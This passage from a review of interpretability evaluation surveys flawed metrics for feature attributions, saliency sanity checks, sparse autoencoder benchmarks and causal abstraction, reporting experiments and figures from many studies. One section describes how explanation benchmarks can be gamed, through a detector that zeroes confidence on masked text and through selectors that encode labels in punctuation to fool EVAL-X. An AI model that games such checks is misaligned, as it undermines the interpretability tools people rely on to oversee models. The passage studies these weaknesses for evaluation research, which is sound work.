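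The problem extends to explanations that models write in plain language. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two metrics that each classify such an explanation as faithful or unfaithful. On one set of questions, the classifications differed in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

Faithfulness metrics disagree often enough that a paper calling a method "more faithful" needs to name the metric it used. The rate of disagreement depends heavily on which metrics and explanation methods a study includes, so a single overall figure wouldn't mean much.

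### When different answers are legitimate

Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations often test different things. If so, two scores can differ without contradicting each other. In the Mary-and-John task, replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Replacing activations with zeros erases this shared information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that work out that a name comes next.

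Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny model built to run a known program, which reports what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection in the model carries only the positions of the letters, and whether it counts as part of the circuit depends on what replaces its value. Zeros destroy the positions, so the connection counts. A value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same for every input, so the connection doesn't count. Conmy and colleagues had taken the circuit defined by zeros as the right answer but searched for it with values from other inputs, and none of their three search algorithms fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and compared the results with the circuit defined by the same kind of replacement as the search. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

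An ablation can also measure something other than what the researchers intended. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 study of models trained to have simpler circuits, good scores were much easier to get when the ablation used values from a paired prompt rather than averages. But both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the output. The study therefore used averages, which gave more complete circuits.

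Shanklin and colleagues make a similar argument about attributions. A list of important features has no definite meaning until someone decides what the list is for, and the setting can help decide that. US lenders who reject an applicant must state the principal reasons, and under official guidance these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, not merely sound plausible. But the guidance allows more than one point of comparison, such as the average applicant or the average among those who narrowly passed, so even a legal rule does not determine a single metric.

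This defence works when researchers say what the explanation is supposed to account for and choose the test to match. It does not cover every difference described above. The answer to a question about a language model should not depend on whether the researcher averaged before dividing, or on how many sentences went into an average. Random variation does not reflect a different question either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) deals with it by estimating how much a circuit's score changes when only the sample of test examples changes, and comparing any apparent loss of faithfulness with that change. Some choices also have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified as edges should be tested on edges.

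When the right ablation is unclear, researchers can run several. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing certain attention heads made the models give ordinary sums 100% of the time, whether the heads were replaced with zeros, an average or a value specific to each input. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions with zeros as with averages. Running several ablations can also expose a misleading score. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, a comparison set of attention heads appeared highly faithful in one model when zeros replaced all the other heads, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

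## Which metrics for feature attributions were later found faulty?

Several popular metrics for feature attributions have turned out to be faulty, and researchers have often responded by proposing a modified metric. The problems began with the deletion test, which gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels greyed out. The model's confidence may then fall because the input looks strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

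### Retraining after deletion

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new copy from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost in the first test had to come from missing information.

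Hooker and colleagues proposed a metric called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of each training and test image by importance. The tester replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with an average colour, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A steeper fall in accuracy means a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets. Basic methods such as plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that combine many noisy maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, clearly beat a random ranking.

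Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained one whose accuracy is measured. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

Their own test on artificial data shows why the difference matters. It has 16 features, of which only 4 are related to the label, and the worst possible ranking puts the 12 unrelated features first. Without retraining, removing those features quickly lowers accuracy, so the worst ranking looks good. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy holds until all 12 are gone. But the original model does use those 12 features, because all 16 share a source of random noise and a linear model can use the unrelated features to cancel it. ROAR correctly measures which features hold information about the label,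 while the plain deletion test partly measures which features this model relies on.

The plain deletion test is therefore valid only if the altered inputs still look normal enough to the model. It remains in use. *DocXEval* included Samek and colleagues' version in 2026, and in the same year Gipiškis and Kurasova called Petsiuk and colleagues' version popular. They chose it as the worked example for their documentation card, which warns that a method could score well by picking pixels whose removal makes an image look unnatural. The card advises against using the metric without a second test or a correction for unnatural inputs. (It also describes a good score as "high", although lower is better in the original.)

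### The shape of the missing region

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) also identified a fault in ROAR in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the tester greys it out. A new network trained on these images can still get every answer right, because the grey patch is always where the object was. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a good explanation a bad score.

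Rong and colleagues express the problem as an equation:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, x′ is the altered image, M is the mask that records which pixels are missing, and I is the amount of information one variable provides about another. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is how much the remaining pixel values reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second term is how much the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term is how much more the mask reveals about the class once the altered image is known. If every missing pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is close to zero and the left side includes nearly all of the mask's information about the class.

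This leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, it predicted the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their replacement, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD finds all the missing values at once by solving a system of equations. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

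The new filling greatly reduced an inconsistency that Tomsett and colleagues had also found, in which methods rank differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it now had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

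### Blurry maps

ROAD didn't fix all of ROAR's problems. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) blurred existing attribution maps without using any information about the model or the image. The blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small.

Blurring groups the highest-scoring pixels into solid patches, and removing a patch destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues showed this by choosing pixels in two ways that ignore the model. On photographs of birds, removing a random 50% of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

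They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. In a simplified version of their example, each image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first pixel. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible ROAR score, because no retrained network can predict the label without that pixel. It gets this score even if the original model used only the second pixel.

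The blurring experiment by itself is weaker evidence of a fault than the random rectangles. Blurring can remove noise from a map, and a less noisy map may rank the pixels more accurately even though it contains no new information. That explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangles, which have no underlying accurate ranking to recover.

An earlier hint of the problem came from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Its maps did slightly worse on ROAR than the smoother maps of two competing methods, and smoothing its own maps closed the gap.

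Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its score, and they warn that a ranking based on ROAR alone can mislead. Both metrics are therefore still usable, mainly for comparing maps of similar smoothness. They describe ROAR as widely used, and their list of papers that rely on it includes one from 2025. It is less clear how many recent papers use ROAD.

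### Explanations that ignore the model

Another test checks whether an explanation depends on the model. Some heatmaps look convincing only because they trace the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random values, and made the heatmap again. They continued towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network was random. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

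Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner-looking maps by discarding negative gradients, failed on every network and dataset tested. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The maps stayed similar if the comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, but with the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

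Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures came from the choice of task. One of the original datasets consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. A trained network should respond to the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because there is nothing else in the image. The two networks' heatmaps will then look alike even if the explanation method works perfectly.

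They therefore built tasks in which the correct heatmap should look different from a random network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the espresso determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted it.

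Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they argue that a fair version of the test may be too easy to pass. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed their version, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. Their evidence is example heatmaps from simple tasks. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging heatmaps by eye, though in these tasks the right answer was known in advance.

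In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly outperformed several gradient-based methods on a deletion-style test of faithfulness. They give two reasons for the mismatch.

One problem is that the randomisation test favours noise. The structural similarity index, a common way to compare heatmaps, includes a term that grows when two maps vary together. Two maps of pure random noise don't, so their similarity is close to the minimum, which counts as an excellent result on the test. Plain gradients are known to be noisy, which could explain part of their success.

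The other is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful heatmap should give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly related to the original scores, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

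Several of these critics had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result. The deletion-style test they used for comparison also has the weaknesses described above, although they filled the missing regions with blurred copies to keep the images more natural. Their proof about noise doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is enough to show that the test they criticized can't rank explanation methods. That test is still useful as a basic check, because a method whose explanations never change is suspect on a task where the correct explanation should change.

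Dembinsky and colleagues describe a 2024 revision in which Hedström and colleagues average the test's results over several noisy copies of each input to stabilise the explanations. Averaging should reduce the advantage of noisy methods, but it would not by itself solve the problem of the intact lower layers.

Researchers also still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier with built-in explanations and reported that randomising the weights changed the heatmaps substantially. This use is easier to defend than a ranking, because the paper checks whether its own heatmaps depend on the model's weights. But noise could still account for part of a large change.

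### Raising the score without improving the explanation

The faults described so far could mislead an honest researcher. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone could raise a score on purpose. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They mainly tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues' two metrics for text.

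Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a fall from 70% to 40% gives a score of 0.3. But text with words missing is easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. Their system used the original model's answer for full texts, but reported zero confidence in the original label when the detector recognised a text without its highlighted words. This would raise the score in the example to 0.7.

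The table shows the average comprehensiveness on a set of film reviews for four ways of highlighting words. The model's accuracy on full reviews was the same before and after.

| Highlighting method | Original score | Score with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights scored far higher with the detector than any real method did without it. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average for these reviews because the model was already confident when it saw only the highlighted words, which left little room for improvement. On a set of yes-or-no questions, sufficiency rose by 0.20.

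This makes both metrics open to gaming, but only by someone who controls the model. A team that compares several explanation methods on one fixed model can't use the trick, though unnatural inputs may still distort its scores. The danger is greater when a team trains a model to produce its own explanations and optimises it for these scores. *DocXEval* still used sufficiency in 2026.

Hsia and colleagues also tried to game EVAL-X, a 2021 metric designed to catch a different kind of cheating. Some systems have one part that selects words as an explanation and another that predicts the label from those words alone. The first part can encode the label in its selection, for example by choosing a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictions will be accurate, but the punctuation explains nothing. EVAL-X therefore gives the selected words to an independent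 model trained on texts with random words missing, so the code shouldn't help it predict the label. Hsia and colleagues found simple codes that still got the best possible scores, so EVAL-X can miss the cheating it was designed to catch.

### Exclusions and repairs

Dembinsky and colleagues examined four metrics closely and left them out of their review of automatic metrics, but a flawed assumption was the reason for only one, Alignment. Alignment measures how strongly a heatmap correlates with the original image, on the theory that a good heatmap should resemble what it explains. A method that returned the image itself would therefore get a perfect score.

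The other three have different problems. Explanatory Power uses word scores to summarize each document, then tests how well those summaries help to classify documents. Dembinsky and colleagues object that this measures how useful the model and explanation are together, so it can't isolate the quality of the explanation.

The remaining two metrics apply to counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to alter the model's decision. Feature Diversity counts how many different features change across all the counterfactuals for a dataset, but it is unclear whether a high or a low number is better. Mutual Information favours counterfactuals whose changed features are independent of one another, so it can favour impossible cases, such as a loan applicant who gains twenty years of work experience without getting older.

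These arguments are about what the metrics mean and don't rest on experiments. The review cites only one paper for each metric, so it doesn't show whether anyone used them in 2025 or 2026. Its exclusions also don't separate the faulty metrics from the sound ones, because it includes the deletion test, ROAR and the randomisation test, which all have known faults.

The review's groups show how correcting old metrics adds new ones. It lists ten papers on metrics that retrain the model, and describes retraining as a response to the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. Its five papers on the randomisation test include Binder and colleagues' critique and Hedström and colleagues' revision. The deletion group includes ROAD and a variant that divides the change in the model's output by the size of the change to the input, also to offset the effect of unnatural inputs. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain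 (GOAR)* (2024) discusses the same leak that led to ROAD and proposes another version of ROAR.

Some of the growth to more than 400 metrics therefore comes from researchers finding mistakes and trying to fix them. The review doesn't mark which metrics are repairs, so their share is unknown. Papers continue to use the original metrics, so the repaired versions add to the total instead of replacing them.

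## Which metrics for mechanistic interpretability were later found faulty?

Metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have failed tests similar to those that attribution metrics failed, and so has a popular method for checking whether a network follows a particular algorithm. These failures vary in seriousness. A metric is *invalid* if its score doesn't depend on the quality it is supposed to measure, or improves as that quality gets worse. It is *too weak* to support a claim if better explanations tend to score higher but a high score is also possible when the claim is false. It is *too noisy* to rank similar methods if it separates good methods from bad ones but small differences in score are mostly due to chance. Researchers should stop using invalid metrics, but weak ones are still useful alongside a baseline, and more data can often fix noisy ones.

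### How researchers score sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder determines which latents are active on a piece of text, and how strongly. The model's internal activity at a given point is a list of numbers, and the decoder gives each latent a direction, which is a list of the same length. The decoder rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by how strongly its latent is active. Researchers hope these directions match the model's features, which are the directions the model uses to represent concepts. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with, so researchers rely on proxies.

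The simplest proxy is how well the SAE rebuilds the activity, often expressed as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity.

SAEBench adds proxies for how useful the latents are. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents capture a concept. The tester takes texts with and without some attribute, such as being in French, finds the *k* latents that best separate the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench also computes the automated interpretability score for a random sample of latents. RAVEL tests causal editing. The tester replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and lets the model continue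 the text. Ideally, the continuation places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score is higher when the intended change occurs and when other attributes stay the same.

### Random models

Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps by randomising the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so scores on a metric that detects learned concepts should drop sharply. As a control, they also fed the normal models fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input, which leaves nothing consistent for a latent to respond to.

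For each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote a description, then judged whether highlighted tokens in texts were the ones that activate the latent. In the largest model, the SAEs scored about the same on trained and random weights, and only the control fell to near chance. Explained variance was often similar too. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, so the problem seems to grow with model size.

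This is probably because many latents respond to a single token. Even in a random network, every occurrence of a token starts out as the same list of numbers, so a latent can detect that token without reflecting its meaning. One latent from an untrained network was most active on the word "trainers", in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. A language model can easily predict when such a latent will be active, so the latent scores well.

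Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew towards the later layers in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still scored well. An average over all latents hides this difference. They also tested an SAE with very few latents, only four of them active at a time. It reconstructed the model's activity much worse than a normal SAE but had similar interpretability scores.

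A high automated interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The score isn't invalid, though, because the control shows that it falls when latents follow no describable pattern.

People who had worked on these metrics mostly accepted the result but disputed what it implies about SAEs. The online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes a post apparently by Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 study by Bills and colleagues that introduced this kind of score. The writer blames the evaluation methods and bets that latents from random networks are "qualitatively much worse". A commenter also reports, second-hand, that Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks (both co-authors of SAEBench) and others replied that the results were valid but partly due to the scoring procedure.

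Another comment points out that Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token latents and could make little sense of the rest. According to Heap and colleagues, the automated score did distinguish the trained version of that small model from the random one. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title is about the metrics, which fits the evidence better.

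### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and instead randomised part of the SAE, training the rest normally. One baseline had a frozen decoder, so each latent kept a random direction throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, so the patterns that activate each latent stayed random. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which limited them to a turn of about 37 degrees.

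If the usual metrics detect learned features, fully trained SAEs should score well above the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines roughly matched them on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The three baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table shows averages over three seeds for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

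| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Of the three baselines, the one that did best at probing did worst at editing, and none matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two types of SAE and three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

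The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a substantial match. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a real feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

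The remaining problem is still serious, because scores that should have dropped sharply fell only modestly. Even with a random encoder, a single latent classified texts correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

Their test on artificial data is also evidence against explained variance. They built activity out of 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, with some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

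All four metrics in this study are too weak to show that an SAE has learned the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of evaluation, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and report the difference between the new SAE's score and theirs on each metric.

### Repeated runs and minimum reliable differences

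*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), written by a co-author of SAEBench, is the most thorough examination of that benchmark. It audits sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL and three other metrics, including sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

Another metric, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether an SAE separates related concepts. The tester trains a classifier for each of four professions, finds the *N* latents whose removal most reduces one classifier's accuracy, and removes them. If the targeted classifier is the one for nurses, and its accuracy falls by 25 percentage points while the other three fall by an average of 5, the score is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

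Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, its training texts might all be about male professors and female nurses, so it can tell the professions apart by gender alone. The tester removes the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias this restores. If the biased classifier gets 60% on balanced texts, a classifier trained without the bias gets 90%, and removing the gender latents raises the biased one to 75%, the score is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

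Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same published SAE, changing only the random seed. Since the SAE was identical each time, any variation was noise. The standard deviation was about 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes, 4.4% for SCR with 10 latents and 39% for TPP with 10 latents. These figures give a minimum reliable difference for comparing two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each:

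minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.776 is the multiplier for 95% confidence when *s* comes from five runs.

For sparse probing with one latent, *s* is 0.009, so the minimum is 0.035. The gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.721 − 0.692 = 0.029. If they had scored each SAE only once, this gap would not have been reliable evidence that the trained SAE was better. (The threshold comes from a different SAE on the same layer of the same model, so it is approximate.)

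Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the minimum to 2.27 *s*, or 0.020, and the gap would then meet it. (The paper's text gives a multiplier of 1.6 for three runs, which doesn't follow from its formula.) But this minimum accounts only for noise in the metric. In the study of frozen SAEs, scores varied between seeds by more than that noise, by 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the baseline, and the gap was not significant in the study's own test.

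### Known features and training curves

A repeatable metric may still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with 16,384 known features. Some of these can be active only when a broader feature is active, much as a text about poodles is also about dogs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, each with 4,096 latents, and measured their true quality by pairing decoder directions with the known features and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measure.

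Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. TPP with 10 latents, a standard setting, had a correlation of −0.03. Its correlation rose to 0.42 on tasks about rarer features that the SAEs had no room for. SCR with 10 latents had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE built from the true features. With 500 latents its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. This test can't cover RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need real text.

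The last part of the audit followed four SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction kept improving, but TPP scores with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs, and SCR scores with 10 latents fell for two. Taken at face value, these scores would mean training made the SAEs worse.

TPP and SCR are therefore invalid as general measures of SAE quality, at least at the settings SAEBench uses. The case against TPP is a little less clear than the headline results suggest, because its correlation with true quality was between 0.65 and 0.77 on three variants of the artificial data. However, those tests used only nine SAEs each, including some deliberately broken ones. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 on one variant to −0.10 on another.

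Chanin doesn't establish a single cause, but suggests that TPP partly measures how an SAE mixes features together. TPP and SCR also depend on how the tester trains the classifiers inside them. Increasing the number of texts per training step from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54. Each metric also uses only two datasets, so the peculiarities of one can have a large effect.

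### Ranking similar autoencoders

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one design choice, which is harder than telling very different ones apart. Chanin trained four variants that differed in a single setting, three times each, and calculated 34 scores for every one. The choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven scores: four basic measures of the SAE, including reconstruction error, RAVEL's main score, and the sae-probes scores with one and five latents. Most of the others varied mainly with the training seed or the point in training. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation with one another of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 among the four similar variants.

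This makes ordinary sparse probing too noisy to rank similar SAEs. Its scores also bunch together near the maximum. On the artificial data, probes with 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin attributes the better results of sae-probes to two design choices. It averages over 113 datasets, so chance results on any one task matter less. It also chooses the classifier's settings by testing several on held-out data, so the score depends less on one arbitrary choice. With one latent, its standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing. But the choice of variant explained only about a quarter of the variation in its scores.

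The metric also misses some faults. Chanin shuffled a working SAE's decoder, so that each latent still activated on the same texts but had another latent's direction. A second damaged SAE had random weights throughout.

| Metric | Working SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (5 latents) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
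| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three metrics use only the encoder, so they can't detect that every direction is wrong. This matters because researchers use the directions to change a model's behaviour, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. A high sae-probes score is evidence about when latents are active, not about what happens when someone strengthens them. RAVEL caught the damage clearly. SCR did too, so it can detect a broken SAE even though it is unreliable for comparing working ones. (TPP also fell, but its score for the working SAE varied by 0.029 between runs.)

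All six scores were lower with fully random weights, so the metrics do reflect some effect of learning. The partly random SAEs were harder to detect because most of their components had still been trained on real activations.

### Human labels

Researchers can also make up for the missing list of features by using concepts that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday photographs labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for latents that are active on exactly the images with that label, and scored the match with F1.

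Because an SAE may split one concept between latents, they also matched labels to small groups of latents. Suppose 10 photographs contain an umbrella. One latent is active on six of them and another on the other four, and neither is active on anything else. Alone, the latents have F1 scores of (2 × 6) / (10 + 6) = 0.75 and (2 × 4) / (10 + 4) = 0.57, but together they match the label perfectly.

A latent for rain can still be matched to "umbrella" by coincidence, because it would also be active on many photographs of umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a street scene with and without an umbrella. The latents matched to "umbrella" should become inactive when the umbrella is removed. Their second metric measures how consistently the matched latents change in the expected direction across these pairs.

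They then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activity. Both new metrics dropped clearly for the untrained SAE and the random activity, but three older ones did not do so reliably:

- CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the vision model's representation stay close together in the SAE's. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones, so CKNNA is invalid as a measure of interpretability. It may still be a fair measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities, which is a different goal.
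- The monosemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. Its average barely changed, even for random activity, so the average is invalid as a score for a whole SAE. MS was meant for single latents, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, and this test doesn't rule out that use.
- The feature monosemanticity score (FMS) tests how well latents predict labelled attributes. It failed on the birds but not on the everyday photographs, so it is too weak to rely on without an untrained SAE for comparison.

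The two new metrics passed a test that their own inventors chose, and they don't always agree. On the everyday photographs, the match scores for groups of latents were almost uncorrelated with the responses to edited images. For one type of SAE on the bird photographs, adding latents improved the match up to a point while the responses to edits got much worse, so a latent can fit people's labels well without tracking the thing they labelled.

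### Matching a network to an algorithm

The remaining case is interchange-intervention accuracy, a metric used in causal abstraction. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the Mary-and-John task, the algorithm might store which name occurs twice and then answer with the other one. A researcher runs the network on two sentences, takes the activity that supposedly stores the repeated name in one run, and copies it into the other. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm's would if its stored name were replaced in the same way. The metric is the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

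Networks rarely store such a variable in a neat set of neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activity into a new list of numbers, some of which should hold the variable. They then swap those numbers and convert the list back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which can only rotate or stretch the activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this limit, under fairly mild assumptions, there is a map for any network and any algorithm that matches the two perfectly. Roughly, the network must give different inputs different internal states, and its remaining layers must be able to produce any answer from some internal state. The map can then use the internal state to identify the input, and select another state that leads to the algorithm's answer. A perfect score may therefore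 show only that the map, rather than the network, computes the answer.

Experiments confirmed that this can happen in practice. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task. The smallest Pythia models can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues still matched them to an algorithm that does it. An earlier study had found that a network's first layer was easier to match to an algorithm than later layers, but this pattern disappeared with flexible maps.

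Interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore invalid when the map is unrestricted. Using only linear maps avoids this problem but misses anything the model stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that models store some concepts that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so if a simple map succeeds on a trained model and fails on a random copy, the score may still be evidence of something the model learned.

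## Why is it so hard to settle which metric is right?

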